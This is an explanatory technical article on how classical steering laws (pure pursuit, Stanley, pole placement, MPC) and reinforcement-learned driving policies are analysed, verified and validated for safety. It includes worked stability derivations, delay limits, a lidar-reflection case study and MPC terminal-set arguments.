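# Safety assurance of learned controllers in autonomous driving: how classical controllers and learned policies are compared and verified

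## What do classical and learned driving controllers compute, and what has to be shown about them?

The controller is the part of a self-driving car's software that issues steering, braking and acceleration commands, usually ten to a hundred times a second. Engineers build controllers in two ways. A classical controller follows a rule, or solves an optimisation problem, that an engineer wrote from a model of how the car moves. A learned policy is a neural network, a large formula whose coefficients (weights) training sets. In research on steering and motion control, that training is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), which uses trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximise a numerical reward.

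Safety assurance means giving good reasons, before a car is deployed, to believe that its controller will not hurt anyone. Classical and learned controllers can both output a steering angle, but engineers can show quite different things about that angle in advance. Pure pursuit, an old and still common classical steering rule, is a one-line formula with a single number to tune. Even a small learned policy has thousands of weights, none of them chosen by a person.

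### Where the controller sits

Gadgil and Tomar (2026), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles*, divide driving software into perception, localization, path planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) into a picture of the surroundings, and localization places the car on a map. Many systems add a prediction step, which estimates where other road users will be in a few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) splits planning into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour such as a lane change, and working out a short trajectory for that behaviour. The last step, control, only has to keep the car close to that trajectory.

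The controller's narrow role matters for safety. In the design described in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018), the planner runs ten times a second and handles obstacles, while the controller runs a hundred times a second and only tracks the trajectory. The paper points out that such controllers usually ignore obstacles, on the assumption that the planner's trajectory is safe. If that trajectory runs through a parked van, the controller will follow it and hit the van.

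Learned policies do not always keep to these boundaries. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to take a one-tenth-scale car through controlled skids along a path drawn by the researchers, so the network replaces only control. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) gives its network the shape of the track instead of a path, so the network also does some planning, though it still relies on motion-capture cameras for the car's position. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) uses a single network to compute a steering angle directly from lidar distances, an arrangement researchers call end-to-end.

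All three teams used small radio-controlled cars, as does much of the research on learned controllers. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) surveys the work on the best-known platform of this kind and describes one more arrangement, the residual policy, which adds the network's output to that of a classical controller.

The more of the pipeline a network replaces, the more of the world we have to model to reason about it. Reasoning about Zhou and colleagues' network requires a model of the car. Reasoning about Ivanov and colleagues' network also requires a model of what a lidar unit reads as the car moves down a corridor, and that model turned out to be the weak spot.

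### A model of the car

Nearly every claim about a driving controller, classical or learned, rests on equations for how the car moves. The simplest set in common use is the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, write it this way:

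dX/dt = v cos ψ

dY/dt = v sin ψ

dψ/dt = (v / L) tan δ

Here X and Y are the coordinates of the middle of the rear axle, ψ is the heading (the direction the car points), v is the speed, L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ is the angle of the front wheels relative to the body. The model leaves out mass and tyres, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly in the direction it points.

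Real tyres slip sideways in a bend, and they slip more as the sideways force grows. So at what speed does the model stop being accurate? Ivanov and colleagues, following a standard textbook, trust it below 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. Polack and colleagues compared it with a much more detailed simulation and arrived at a limit on sideways acceleration instead. For a car at speed v on a curve of radius R that acceleration is v²/R, and they want it below 0.5μg, where g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient of the road, about 1 on dry asphalt. This gives

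v < √(0.5 μ g R)

On a dry curve of 50 m radius, the limit is 15.7 m/s (56 km/h). On a slippery road with μ = 0.3, the limit for the same curve is 8.6 m/s. A street corner of 10 m radius allows only 7 m/s even when dry. The limit therefore depends on the radius of the curve and on friction, which the car usually has to estimate.

Measurements on a full-size car suggest treating the limit with some care. In *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues drove a Hyundai saloon around a winding test track at an average of 13.8 m/s and compared its recorded positions with the models' predictions. After 0.8 seconds the kinematic model was off by 0.40 m on average, against 0.27 m for a model that includes tyre forces. When they computed the predictions in time steps of 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, the kinematic error fell to 0.33 m because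 two errors partly cancelled. Coarser steps make the predicted turn too wide, and a real car also turns too wide when its front tyres slip.

They then had a controller built on the kinematic model follow a gentle slalom. The average error was 0.41 m at 10 m/s and 1.08 m at 15 m/s. The error at 15 m/s was this large even though the car satisfied Polack and colleagues' rule, which allows a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s² on a dry road. The tightest part of the slalom has a radius of about 63 m, so the sideways acceleration at that speed peaks near 3.6 m/s². Published limits for the more detailed bicycle model with simple tyres also differ. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) cites one work that restricts the model to 0.4g and another that restricts it to 0.2g. The limit presumably depends on how much error each user can tolerate. Such a threshold is a rule of thumb for choosing a model,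 and a proof that uses the model also needs an explicit bound on the error.

### Steering by geometry

Pure pursuit picks a point on the path some distance ahead, called the lookahead distance, and steers along the circular arc that leads there. *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm* (Coulter, 1992) gives the standard derivation, which needs only school geometry.

Put the origin at the middle of the rear axle, with the car pointing along the y axis. Call the lookahead distance ℓ and the goal point (x, y), so that x² + y² = ℓ². Now draw the circle that leaves the origin in the direction the car is pointing and passes through the goal point. Its centre lies on the x axis at a distance R, the radius, and because the goal point is on the circle, (R − x)² + y² = R². Multiply this out, put ℓ² in place of x² + y², and the R² terms drop away:

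R = ℓ² / (2x)

Let α be the angle between the car's heading and the straight line to the goal point. Then x = ℓ sin α, and R = ℓ / (2 sin α). The bicycle model supplies the rest. A car moving at v and turning at (v/L) tan δ follows a circle of radius L / tan δ. Setting the two radii equal gives the pure pursuit law:

δ = arctan(2L sin α / ℓ)

For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, a lookahead distance of 10 m and a goal point 1 m to the left of straight ahead, sin α is 0.1. The arc then has a radius of 50 m, and the steering angle is arctan(0.056), or 3.2 degrees. Shortening the lookahead to 5 m with the same offset reduces the radius to 12.5 m and increases the steering angle to 12.6 degrees.

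Coulter found that with a long lookahead, the car returns to the path gently and with little oscillation, but cannot follow a twisty path because no single arc fits one. With a short lookahead, it follows the twists but tends to oscillate, so anyone tuning the rule has to trade smoothness against close tracking. Many later versions lengthen the lookahead as speed increases. Kim and colleagues fit the relation between lookahead and speed to an individual driver's habits.

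The law does not include speed itself. At 20 m/s, the 12.5 m arc would need a sideways acceleration of more than 3g, which no road tyre can deliver, but the formula still returns 12.6 degrees. Coulter lists two main limitations of the method. It assumes that the vehicle responds perfectly, so a sharp steering command at high speed can make the rear end skid. The steering also takes time to move, which delays the vehicle's return to the path.

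The Stanley law does use speed. It takes its name from the Stanford University car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and it reads

δ = θ + arctan(k e / v)

where θ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the path, e is the sideways distance from the front axle to the path, and k is a gain that the engineer sets. The first term lines the car up with the path and the second turns it towards the path, less sharply the faster it is going. With k = 1 per second and a car running parallel to the path but half a metre off it, the law gives 2.9 degrees at 10 m/s and 14 degrees at 2 m/s.

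Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the formula with a search. It uses a model of the car to look for the sequence of commands that will best follow the planned trajectory over the next second or two within stated limits. It applies only the first command, measures the car's new position and solves the problem again. The car that Kong and colleagues drove did this every 0.1 s.

### Steering by a trained network

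A learned policy is also a function from what the car measures to a command. Engineers write it as a = π(s), where s is the state (or the part of it that the sensors supply, the observation), a is the action and π is the policy. The racing network of Czechmanowski and colleagues is a good specimen because they specify it nearly in full. Its observation contains:

- the car's forward and sideways speed and its rate of turn
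- its angle to the track and its distance from the centreline
- the measured steering angle and wheel speed, along with the most recent commands
- the curvature and width of the track at points 30 cm apart ahead of the car

These numbers pass through two layers of 256 units each. Every unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple, fixed nonlinear function to the result. The network outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales to a steering angle of at most 0.5 radians (29 degrees) and a wheel acceleration of at most 5 m/s².

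The connections between the two layers alone account for 256 × 256 = 65,536 weights. An engineer can tell from the pure pursuit law what happens when ℓ doubles, but nobody can tell what happens when a weight doubles by looking at that weight. Although every step of the network's arithmetic can be inspected, inspecting it does not tell a person how the car will behave.

Training starts from a reward, a number that the simulator hands out after each step. Czechmanowski and colleagues give the distance the car has gained along the centreline, or −1 if it leaves the track. Ivanov and colleagues give 10 for each step without a crash, subtract a little for large steering angles, and give −100 for a crash. Zhou and colleagues add up eight weighted terms. The aim of training is then to find the policy with the highest expected return,

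J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything random in the simulation, and γ is a discount factor just under 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Czechmanowski and colleagues use γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.05 s, so a reward five seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. During training the network puts out a spread of possible commands, and the program draws one of them at random. A second network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect from each state. If the drawn command leads to more than that estimate, the program shifts the weights so that the command becomes more likely in similar states, and if it leads to less, less likely. The difference between outcome and estimate is the advantage, A. PPO adds a brake. Let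 ρ be the probability of the command under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO then maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two ends of the range and ε is often 0.2. Once a good command has become 20% more likely, pushing it further earns nothing, so one lucky batch of driving cannot overturn the whole policy. The racing policy took 120 million steps of this, which is about 69 days of simulated driving.

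Evans and colleagues' benchmark shows how much the reward and the amount of training matter. They trained end-to-end racing networks for 50,000 steps on several rewards. Cars trained with a reward for progress, much like the one Czechmanowski and colleagues used, covered about half a lap on average before crashing, while those rewarded for imitating a classical controller covered around 90% of a lap. The two studies used different observations and simulators, so this is not a controlled comparison between them. But knowing that a network was trained by reinforcement learning to make progress is very little help in predicting how well it drives.

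All this happens in a simulator, where the car behaves differently from the physical car. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which changes the simulator's parameters from one training run to the next so that the policy must handle a range of slightly different vehicles. For a racing drone, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the mass by 5% either way and the drag and inertia by 10%, and adds a random delay of up to 40 milliseconds between command and response.

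Randomizing the car's parameters during training can make the learned policy slower. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained policies with increasing amounts of randomization and measured lap times and how far the car strayed over the track edge. With more variation in tyre friction, the car lapped more slowly but strayed less. When they varied every parameter of the car, it lapped more slowly and strayed more than when they varied friction alone. Their explanation is that the network had no record of past actions, so it could not work out which version of the car it was controlling, and training settled on a cautious style that would work for all of them.

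Domain randomization also comes with no guarantee for steering. Theorists have bounded the sim-to-real gap under randomization, but according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), every known bound requires at least a finite set of possible actions, and a steering angle can take any value in a range.

### What there is to show

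Expected return is an average, so a policy that laps very fast and crashes once in a thousand laps can easily score better than a slower one that never crashes. A safety claim instead covers every case within a stated set. In Ivanov and colleagues' work, for example, the safety property is that the car must never come within 0.3 m of either wall. This property is meaningful only under stated conditions. The car starts somewhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the corridor and runs for seven seconds at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 m/s and rounding one right-angled turn. The corridor has known dimensions, and the lidar returns the true distance to the wall. For a car on public roads, the corresponding list of conditions is the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system is designed to work. That list is far longer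 and much harder to write down.

Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, by proof or by systematic checking. Validation means showing that the specification, and the models behind it, are right for the real world. Ivanov and colleagues did some of each, with different results. They used a software tool to verify that a small network, with 21 lidar inputs, two layers of 64 units and about 5,600 weights, always kept its distance from the walls in the model. On the real car, the network completed nine of ten runs without hitting a wall when most of the reflective surfaces in the corridor were covered, but none of ten in the corridor as it normally was. Shiny surfaces deflected the laser pulses, so the lidar registered open space where there was a wall.

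The proof was correct, but it assumed a corridor without reflections. A second network of the same size, which the tool had failed to verify within its time limit, had eight safe runs out of ten in the same unmodified corridor, while the verified network had none. Ten short runs are a small sample, but the difference is large, and it is the opposite of what ranking controllers by whether a proof exists would predict. Validation also has to determine whether 0.3 m was the right margin, which cannot be computed from the model.

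Classical controllers need both kinds of work too. Coulter reports that his group at Carnegie Mellon University copied old pure pursuit code onto a new vehicle and used it steadily for about three months. The vehicle followed most paths acceptably but occasionally lost one completely. When Coulter rewrote the program, he discovered that parts of the old code used a lookahead distance of 18 m and other parts used 4.5 m. The group reasonably took this as a sign of the method's robustness. But the software had not correctly implemented a one-line law whose derivation was correct, and months of driving had not exposed the fault.

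Three different claims tend to travel under the word "safe", and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One property to show is that the controller is stable. Roughly, this means that if a gust or a bump pushes the car off its path, the car comes back and stays close. Stability analysis always treats the car and the controller together, as a closed loop, and it requires a path or state for the car to return to. The corridor network has no reference path, so one would first have to define what it should return to. Stability also doesn't ensure that the car avoids obstacles, as the parked van example showed.

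Another property to show is that the controller respects limits. A learned policy can meet limits on the command itself with almost no extra work. Zhou and colleagues' software confines the steering to 26.35 degrees either way, the physical limit of their car, whatever the policy's weights are. Limits on what the car then does, such as its sideways acceleration or its position in the lane, are harder to guarantee because they depend on the road and the tyres. Kong and colleagues' controller had hard bounds on the steering angle and on how fast it could change, but their car still ran 1.08 m off its slalom path on average. That is more than the 0.93 m or so that a car 1.85 m wide has on each side when centred in a 3.7 m lane.

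Passengers and pedestrians care about whether the car crashes. An unstable car can weave from side to side for a while without hitting anything. To show that a car will not crash during a whole journey, one has to account for the controller, the car, the accuracy of the sensors and the planner's trajectory, and make some assumption about how other road users will behave.

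## What can be proved about pure pursuit and other steering laws?

Engineers can prove on paper that a classical steering law is stable, and for pure pursuit the proof takes about a page. Pure pursuit is widely used, and it is the most common path-tracking method on one-tenth-scale racing cars, according to Evans and colleagues' survey.

### Pure pursuit on a straight road

Take a straight path, a constant speed v and the kinematic bicycle model. Let e be the car's sideways offset from the path and ψ the angle between its heading and the path, both positive to the left. The proof linearises the equations, which means replacing each curved function with its tangent near e = 0 and ψ = 0. For small angles, sin ψ is close to ψ, so the offset changes at the rate

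e′ = vψ

The goal point lies on the path a distance ℓ ahead. If the car is to the left of the path and also points left, the goal point is to its right, at an angle of about ψ + e/ℓ. Pure pursuit drives along an arc of curvature 2 sin α / ℓ, and the car's rate of turn is its speed times that curvature. This gives

ψ′ = −(2v/ℓ²)(e + ℓψ)

The wheelbase has cancelled out. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second leaves a single equation for the offset:

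e″ + (2v/ℓ)e′ + (2v²/ℓ²)e = 0

A weight on a spring with a damper obeys an equation of the same form. To solve it, try an offset proportional to exp(st), where s is a number to be found. The equation holds if

s² + (2v/ℓ)s + 2v²/ℓ² = 0

The left-hand side is the characteristic polynomial of the closed loop, and its roots are s = (v/ℓ)(−1 ± i). The real part of a root gives the rate at which an offset grows or decays, and the imaginary part gives the frequency at which it oscillates. Both roots have real part −v/ℓ, which is negative at any forward speed, so every small offset dies away.

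The polynomial also shows how the car returns to the path. Engineers write such polynomials as s² + 2ζωs + ω², where ζ is the damping ratio. A loop with ζ = 0 oscillates forever, and one with ζ of 1 or more returns without oscillating. Here ω = √2 v/ℓ, and ζ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, at any speed and lookahead distance. With a 10 m lookahead, a car that starts half a metre off the path and parallel to it crosses the path after about 24 m and overshoots by 2 cm, at both 5 m/s and 25 m/s. If we measure progress in metres travelled instead of seconds, v disappears from the equations, so the result also holds while the car brakes or accelerates, provided that ℓ stays fixed.

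### Adding a delay

That result conflicts with experience. Coulter found that a short lookahead makes a vehicle oscillate. The result leaves out the delays from sensors, computation and the steering mechanism, which Festl and Stolz (2025), in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, put at up to a few hundred milliseconds in real vehicles.

Suppose that the steering responds to measurements that are T seconds old. In the characteristic equation, a delay multiplies the steering terms by exp(−sT):

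s² + (2v/ℓ)(s + v/ℓ) exp(−sT) = 0

This equation has infinitely many roots, but we need only the smallest delay at which one of them stops decaying. At that delay the car weaves steadily at some frequency ω, so put s = iω:

ω² = (2v/ℓ)(v/ℓ + iω) exp(−iωT)

The two sides are complex numbers and must agree in size and in angle. Write w for ωℓ/v. Equal sizes require w⁴ = 4w² + 4, so w² = 2 + 2√2 and w = 2.197. The left side is a positive real number, so the angles must cancel on the right: ωT = arctan w = 1.144 radians. Dividing one result by the other gives the limit:

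T < (1.144 / 2.197) ℓ/v ≈ 0.52 ℓ/v

The car must travel no more than about half its lookahead distance ℓ before the steering responds. With a delay of 0.5 s at 20 m/s, ℓ must exceed about 19 m. At that minimum, the car weaves with a wavelength of 2.86ℓ, or about 55 m here.

The oscillation would bother drivers well before the delay reached this limit. The same equation gives a damping ratio of about 0.62 at half the limit but only 0.17 at four fifths of it, where each swing is more than half as large as the one before. Making the lookahead distance ℓ proportional to speed, as in *Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), helps because the limit is then the same at every speed. If ℓ is the distance covered in one second, the limit is 0.52 s.

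### How this compares with the published analyses

Murphy (1994), in *Analysis of Robotic Vehicle Steering and Controller Delay*, analysed this loop for a military HMMWV that NIST, the US standards institute, had equipped to follow lane markings by camera at up to 90 km/h. Ollero and Heredia (1995), in *Stability analysis of mobile robot path tracking*, studied pure delay for straight paths and paths of constant curvature. In *Stability of autonomous vehicle path tracking with pure delays* (2007), they solved the delay equation directly, as above, and tested two outdoor vehicles, one of them a HMMWV, close to the predicted limit. The predictions held for both vehicles, although the models were simple.

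These analyses also cover lag. With lag, the wheels start turning at once instead of after a delay, but they approach the commanded angle gradually, covering 63% of the way in one time constant τ. With lag and no delay, the loop is stable if ℓ > vτ. Murphy derived this condition for the filter that smooths the camera's measurements. Gallina (2022), in *Development of a pure pursuit lane keeping controller*, obtained it for a steering motor and credits the same bound to Ollero and Heredia.

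Gallina's one-tenth-scale car had a delay of 0.15 s and a lag of 0.17 s. At 1 m/s with a lookahead of 0.5 m, the lag is well below its limit of 0.5 s and the delay is below its limit of 0.26 s, but the two together make the loop unstable. Checking each effect separately would have passed a controller that weaves off the track. It is safe to add the lag to the delay and apply the 0.52 rule to the sum, because a lag shifts the timing less than a delay of the same length and also weakens the response.

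The lookahead ℓ also has an upper limit, because a long lookahead makes the car cut corners. In *A Sim-to-Real Vision-based Lane Keeping System*, Gallina, Grandin and colleagues (2024) kept ℓ below 0.65 m, the radius of the tightest bend. Solving the combined equation for this car at 1 m/s gives a lower limit of about 0.53 m, which leaves a usable range of 12 cm. At just over 1.2 m/s, the lower limit reaches 0.65 m and no usable range remains. The team widened the range by adding a term proportional to how fast the angle to the goal point changes. They used the stability calculation to choose the term's size, since too large a term also made the loop unstable.

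On this car, a small neural network estimated the angle to the goal point from camera images. The proof therefore applies to the steering law that uses this estimate, and it assumes the estimate is correct.

Another way to handle delay is to correct for the car's movement while a computer processes a camera image. The goal point stays fixed on the road during that time, so Murphy proposed measuring the car's movement with inertial sensors and steering toward the goal point's current position relative to the car.

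### The Stanley law

The Stanley law admits a stronger proof because it measures the offset at the front axle, which moves in the direction the front wheels point. The law aims the wheels at the path at an angle of arctan(ke/v), so the offset obeys

e′ = −v sin(arctan(ke/v)) = −ke / √(1 + (ke/v)²)

The equation uses no small-angle approximation. Its right-hand side always has the opposite sign to e, so the front axle approaches the path from any distance as long as the wheels can reach the commanded angle. Far from the path, the axle approaches at nearly the car's speed. Near the path, the offset shrinks exponentially with a time constant of 1/k and does not overshoot. Gabriel Hoffmann and colleagues, who published the law in 2007, proved global asymptotic stability for the kinematic model, so convergence does not depend on starting close to the path, whereas the pure pursuit proof above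 covers only small errors.

Global stability does not imply tolerance of delay. If we linearise the Stanley loop and add a delay as before, a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase and k = 1 per second tolerates about 0.47 s at 5 m/s but only 0.18 s at 20 m/s. Even with k close to zero, the limit at 20 m/s is 0.22 s, because the law turns the wheels by the full heading error at every speed and a faster car responds more sharply to the same wheel angle. A pure pursuit controller with a 20 m lookahead tolerates 0.52 s at 20 m/s. Hoffmann and colleagues' global proof does not cover the terms for tyre behaviour and the steering motor that they added to the version that raced.

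### Choosing the roots

Pure pursuit and the Stanley law come with their roots built in. An engineer can instead choose the roots and work back to the controller, a method called pole placement ("pole" is the control engineer's word for a root of the characteristic polynomial). Sabaa and Emam (2026), in *Closing the Regenerative-Energy Gap in Learned Path Following*, did this for a simulated electric car with a 4 m wheelbase. Their controller sets the rate at which the steering angle δ changes:

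δ′ = −K₁e − K₂ψ − K₃δ

Together with the linearised car, this gives the polynomial

s³ + K₃s² + (v/L)K₂s + (v²/L)K₁

The chosen roots are −1.5, −2.5 and −5, all real and negative, so errors decay without oscillation. Multiplying out (s + 1.5)(s + 2.5)(s + 5) gives s³ + 9s² + 23.75s + 18.75. At 5 m/s, v/L is 1.25 and v²/L is 6.25, so matching the coefficients gives K₁ = 3, K₂ = 19 and K₃ = 9.

With fixed gains, the roots would move as speed changes. Gain scheduling keeps the roots in place by varying the gains with speed, here K₁ in proportion to 1/v² and K₂ in proportion to 1/v. At 8 m/s the gains fall to about 1.2 and 11.9. Near standstill the formulas would give very large gains, so Sabaa and Emam hold them constant below 0.5 m/s. The linear loop remains stable there but performs less well.

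They say their stability result is local and does not prove global stability for the nonlinear system with changing curvature and limited actuators. Their main test starts at 3 m/s, half a metre off the path with a heading error of 0.1 radians. At that point the feedback terms alone command a steering rate of about 7.3 radians per second, but the simulated steering is limited to 0.4. While the steering is at its limit, the car does not obey the equation whose roots they placed. On the S-shaped test track, their controller and a Stanley controller both oscillated and exceeded the lateral acceleration limit of 2.5 m/s², probably in large part because of the steering rate limit.

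The proof treats speed as constant, but a speed-scheduled controller that is stable at every fixed speed can still become unstable when the speed changes quickly.

### What the proofs contribute to assurance

These proofs are useful in practice because they need few inputs. For pure pursuit, a reviewer can check the limit with a calculator, using only the speed, the lookahead distance and the delay. The limit also shows how much extra delay a car can tolerate. At 20 m/s with a lookahead of 25 m, a car becomes unstable when the delay reaches 0.65 s. If its delay is normally 0.3 s, it has a margin of 0.35 s for problems such as a computer slowing down.

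Engineers can then test near that limit. On a closed track, they could add artificial delay in software and watch for weaving with a wavelength of about 70 m as the total delay nears 0.65 s. If the car starts to weave at 0.45 s, the model is missing something, perhaps a lag in the steering, and it will have taken only a few runs to find out. Testers of a learned policy have less guidance on where to test because they can't get a comparable number from its weights.

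A model and a real vehicle can agree on stability but differ in tracking accuracy. Castaño, Ollero and colleagues (2004), in *Synthesis of a Spatial Lookahead Path Tracking Controller*, tuned a controller related to pure pursuit using a stability limit of the same form, ℓ ≥ vτ, and tested it on a 700 kg electric vehicle. On a U-turn of 10 m radius at 1 m/s, the largest deviation was 4 cm in simulation and 11 cm on the vehicle. They suspected that the difference came from steering-column behaviour missing from their model.

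### Where the proofs stop

The delay in these proofs is constant, which is an idealisation. In *Impact of Network-Induced Delays on Autonomous Vehicle Steering Stability*, Li, Lu and colleagues simulated a car whose steering loop runs over a communications network. The predicted stability limits matched the simulated lane keeping. Designing for the actual variation in delay, rather than for its average, cut the lateral error by more than 54%, but oscillations remained when the network lost many packets.

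The proof holds only within a band around the path because tyre grip is limited. When a car is e metres off a straight path and parallel to it, pure pursuit steers it back with an initial sideways acceleration of 2v²e/ℓ². At 20 m/s with a 19 m lookahead, that is about 2.2 m/s² for each metre of offset. Polack and colleagues' limit for the kinematic model, 0.5μg, then allows an offset of about 2.2 m on a dry road but less than 0.7 m on a slippery one with μ = 0.3. If a planner suddenly moves the path one metre sideways on that slippery road, the proof no longer applies.

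A stability proof for straight roads does not cover the steady error that can appear on bends. Gallina showed that pure pursuit follows a circle exactly only if the car turns as much as the formula specifies. Most cars understeer, meaning that they turn less as speed rises. Murphy's HMMWV needed an extra 0.8 degrees of steering for each g of sideways acceleration. With the same figure, a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase would turn only 83% as much as specified at 20 m/s. On a bend of 200 m radius with a 20 m lookahead, it would be stable but settle about 20 cm outside the path. *The effects of road curvature on the stability of path-following*, by Vörös and Takács, includes both curvature and delay in the stability analysis, for a controller that also steers in advance for the bend.

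Localisation errors have a similar effect. If the car's estimate of its position is 30 cm out, the proof still holds, but the car converges on a line 30 cm from the path. An error in heading produces an offset of ℓ times the angle, so one degree of error with a 19 m lookahead puts the car 33 cm off. The long lookahead that protects against delay therefore makes the car more sensitive to a badly aligned sensor. *Unscented Transform-based Pure Pursuit Path-Tracking Algorithm under Uncertainty* (2024) modifies the law to account for such uncertainty and presents simulations on straight and circular paths.

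All of these proofs also take the reference path as given. *Proximally Optimal Predictive Control Algorithm for Path Tracking of Self-Driving Cars* points out that near the end of a path there may be no point at the lookahead distance, and pure pursuit can then steer erratically. The equations do not include obstacles, and a larger stability margin makes the car follow the path more reliably even if the path is dangerous.

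## What does model predictive control guarantee, and does the running code keep the guarantee?

Unlike pure pursuit and the Stanley law, model predictive control (MPC) can account for obstacles, road edges and braking limits, because an engineer writes them into its optimisation problem as constraints. Control theorists have proved that an MPC controller satisfies its constraints and settles at its target if the problem has a certain form, the model is accurate and the computer finishes the calculation in time. The software on a real car may meet only some of these conditions.

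### The optimisation problem

At every step the controller measures the car's state, x(0), and searches for the commands u(0), u(1), …, u(N−1) with the lowest total cost

J = c(x(0), u(0)) + … + c(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + F(x(N))

The plan has to satisfy these constraints:

- x(j+1) = f(x(j), u(j)), where f is the model of the car
- every state x(j) and every command u(j) stays within its limits
- the last state, x(N), lies in a chosen set S

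N is the horizon in steps. The stage cost c is usually a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. The terminal cost F and the terminal set S apply only to the end of the plan and are optional. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) describes MPC with and without these terminal conditions as equally standard practice.

Sabaa and Emam left them out of the MPC controller for their simulated electric car. Their horizon is 50 steps of 0.1 s, so the solver must choose 100 numbers, a steering rate and an acceleration for each step. The stage cost sums the squares of the sideways offset, the heading error, the speed error and the two commands, each divided by its largest permitted value. Heading has a weight of 100, offset 10 and the other terms 1. Hard constraints limit the offset to 5 m, the steering rate to 0.4 radians per second and the acceleration to 2.5 m/s². The limit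 on sideways acceleration is an objective, not a hard constraint, so even a perfect solver could return a plan that exceeds it.

### Why a feasible problem stays feasible

A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. When no feasible plan exists, the solver cannot return one, and the theory does not define what the car does next. The proof therefore starts with recursive feasibility, which means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) sets out the conditions that most later work uses.

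The terminal set S must have an escape route that never runs out. From every state x in S, there must be a permitted command κ(x) that keeps the car in S. Suppose that the solver has found a plan that ends at x(N), inside S. The car carries out u(0) and, if the model is exact, arrives at x(1). Now drop the command it has used and add one at the end:

u(1), u(2), …, u(N−1), κ(x(N))

The old commands take the car through states the solver has already checked, and the new one keeps it in S, so the shifted plan is feasible. The same argument applies at every later step.

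This shows that the car stays within its limits, but it could do that without getting any closer to its target. Stability needs a condition on the terminal cost. For every x in S,

F(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ F(x) − c(x, κ(x))

In other words, one more step under κ must reduce F by at least what the step costs. Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan from x. Compared with the old plan, the shifted one no longer includes the cost of the first step, and the fall in F pays for the step at the end. The best plan from x(1) can't cost more than the shifted plan, so

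V(x(1)) ≤ V(x(0)) − c(x(0), u(0))

The stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target, so V falls at every step until the car reaches the target. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. It is like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which can only decrease until the pendulum hangs still. With a mild condition on how fast V grows away from the target, this decrease proves stability.

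The feasibility argument holds for any feasible plan, not just the best one. This is important because a solver that has to stop early may return a plan that is feasible but not optimal.

### A one-second horizon at 20 m/s

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry that blocks the road, and its brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. Its controller has a horizon of 1 s, a constraint against touching the lorry, and no terminal set.

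At a constant 20 m/s, the car covers 20 m in the next second. As long as the gap is larger than that, holding this speed satisfies every constraint, so the solver plans no braking. Under full braking, the car covers 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 m in the same second, so at 20 m/s the problem stays feasible until the gap is down to 17.5 m. By then a collision has been unavoidable for more than a second, and even with full braking from that point, the car hits the lorry at 15 m/s (54 km/h). This happens even though the solver works correctly, because the constraint covers only the next second.

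The fix is to require every plan to end in a state from which the car can still stop. If the plan ends at speed v with a gap g, the condition is g ≥ v²/10. Full braking preserves this condition because each metre travelled reduces both the gap and the stopping distance by one metre. These states therefore form a valid terminal set. After one second of full braking from 20 m/s, the car is doing 15 m/s and needs another 22.5 m to stop. The problem is now feasible only if the initial gap is at least 17.5 + 22.5 = 40 m, which is the true stopping distance from 20 m/s. With the same one-second horizon, braking now first enters the plan at a gap of 60 m.

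*Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, called "Safe Stop". Each plan must end near the middle of the lane, below a maximum speed, and far enough behind the obstacle's predicted position to brake. The paper describes the simpler rule of requiring a complete standstill at the end of each plan as too restrictive. With a horizon of 1 s and the brakes above, that rule would limit the car to 5 m/s.

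Another option is to lengthen the horizon until it covers the whole stop. *Interaction-aware Traffic Prediction and Scenario-based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets the minimum number of steps to the car's speed divided by the product of its braking rate and the step length. With steps of 0.1 s, the car above needs at least 40 steps, or 70 if it is travelling at 35 m/s. Each extra step adds to the solver's computation.

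### Leaving out the terminal conditions

A controller without terminal conditions can still be stable if its horizon is long enough. Grüne gives a formula for how long. It depends on a number M, chosen so that the best plan from any state costs at most M times the cheapest single step from that state. M is small if the car can remove an error quickly and cheaply. If the same M holds for plans of every length, the formula simplifies to

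N > 1 + ln M / ln(M / (M − 1))

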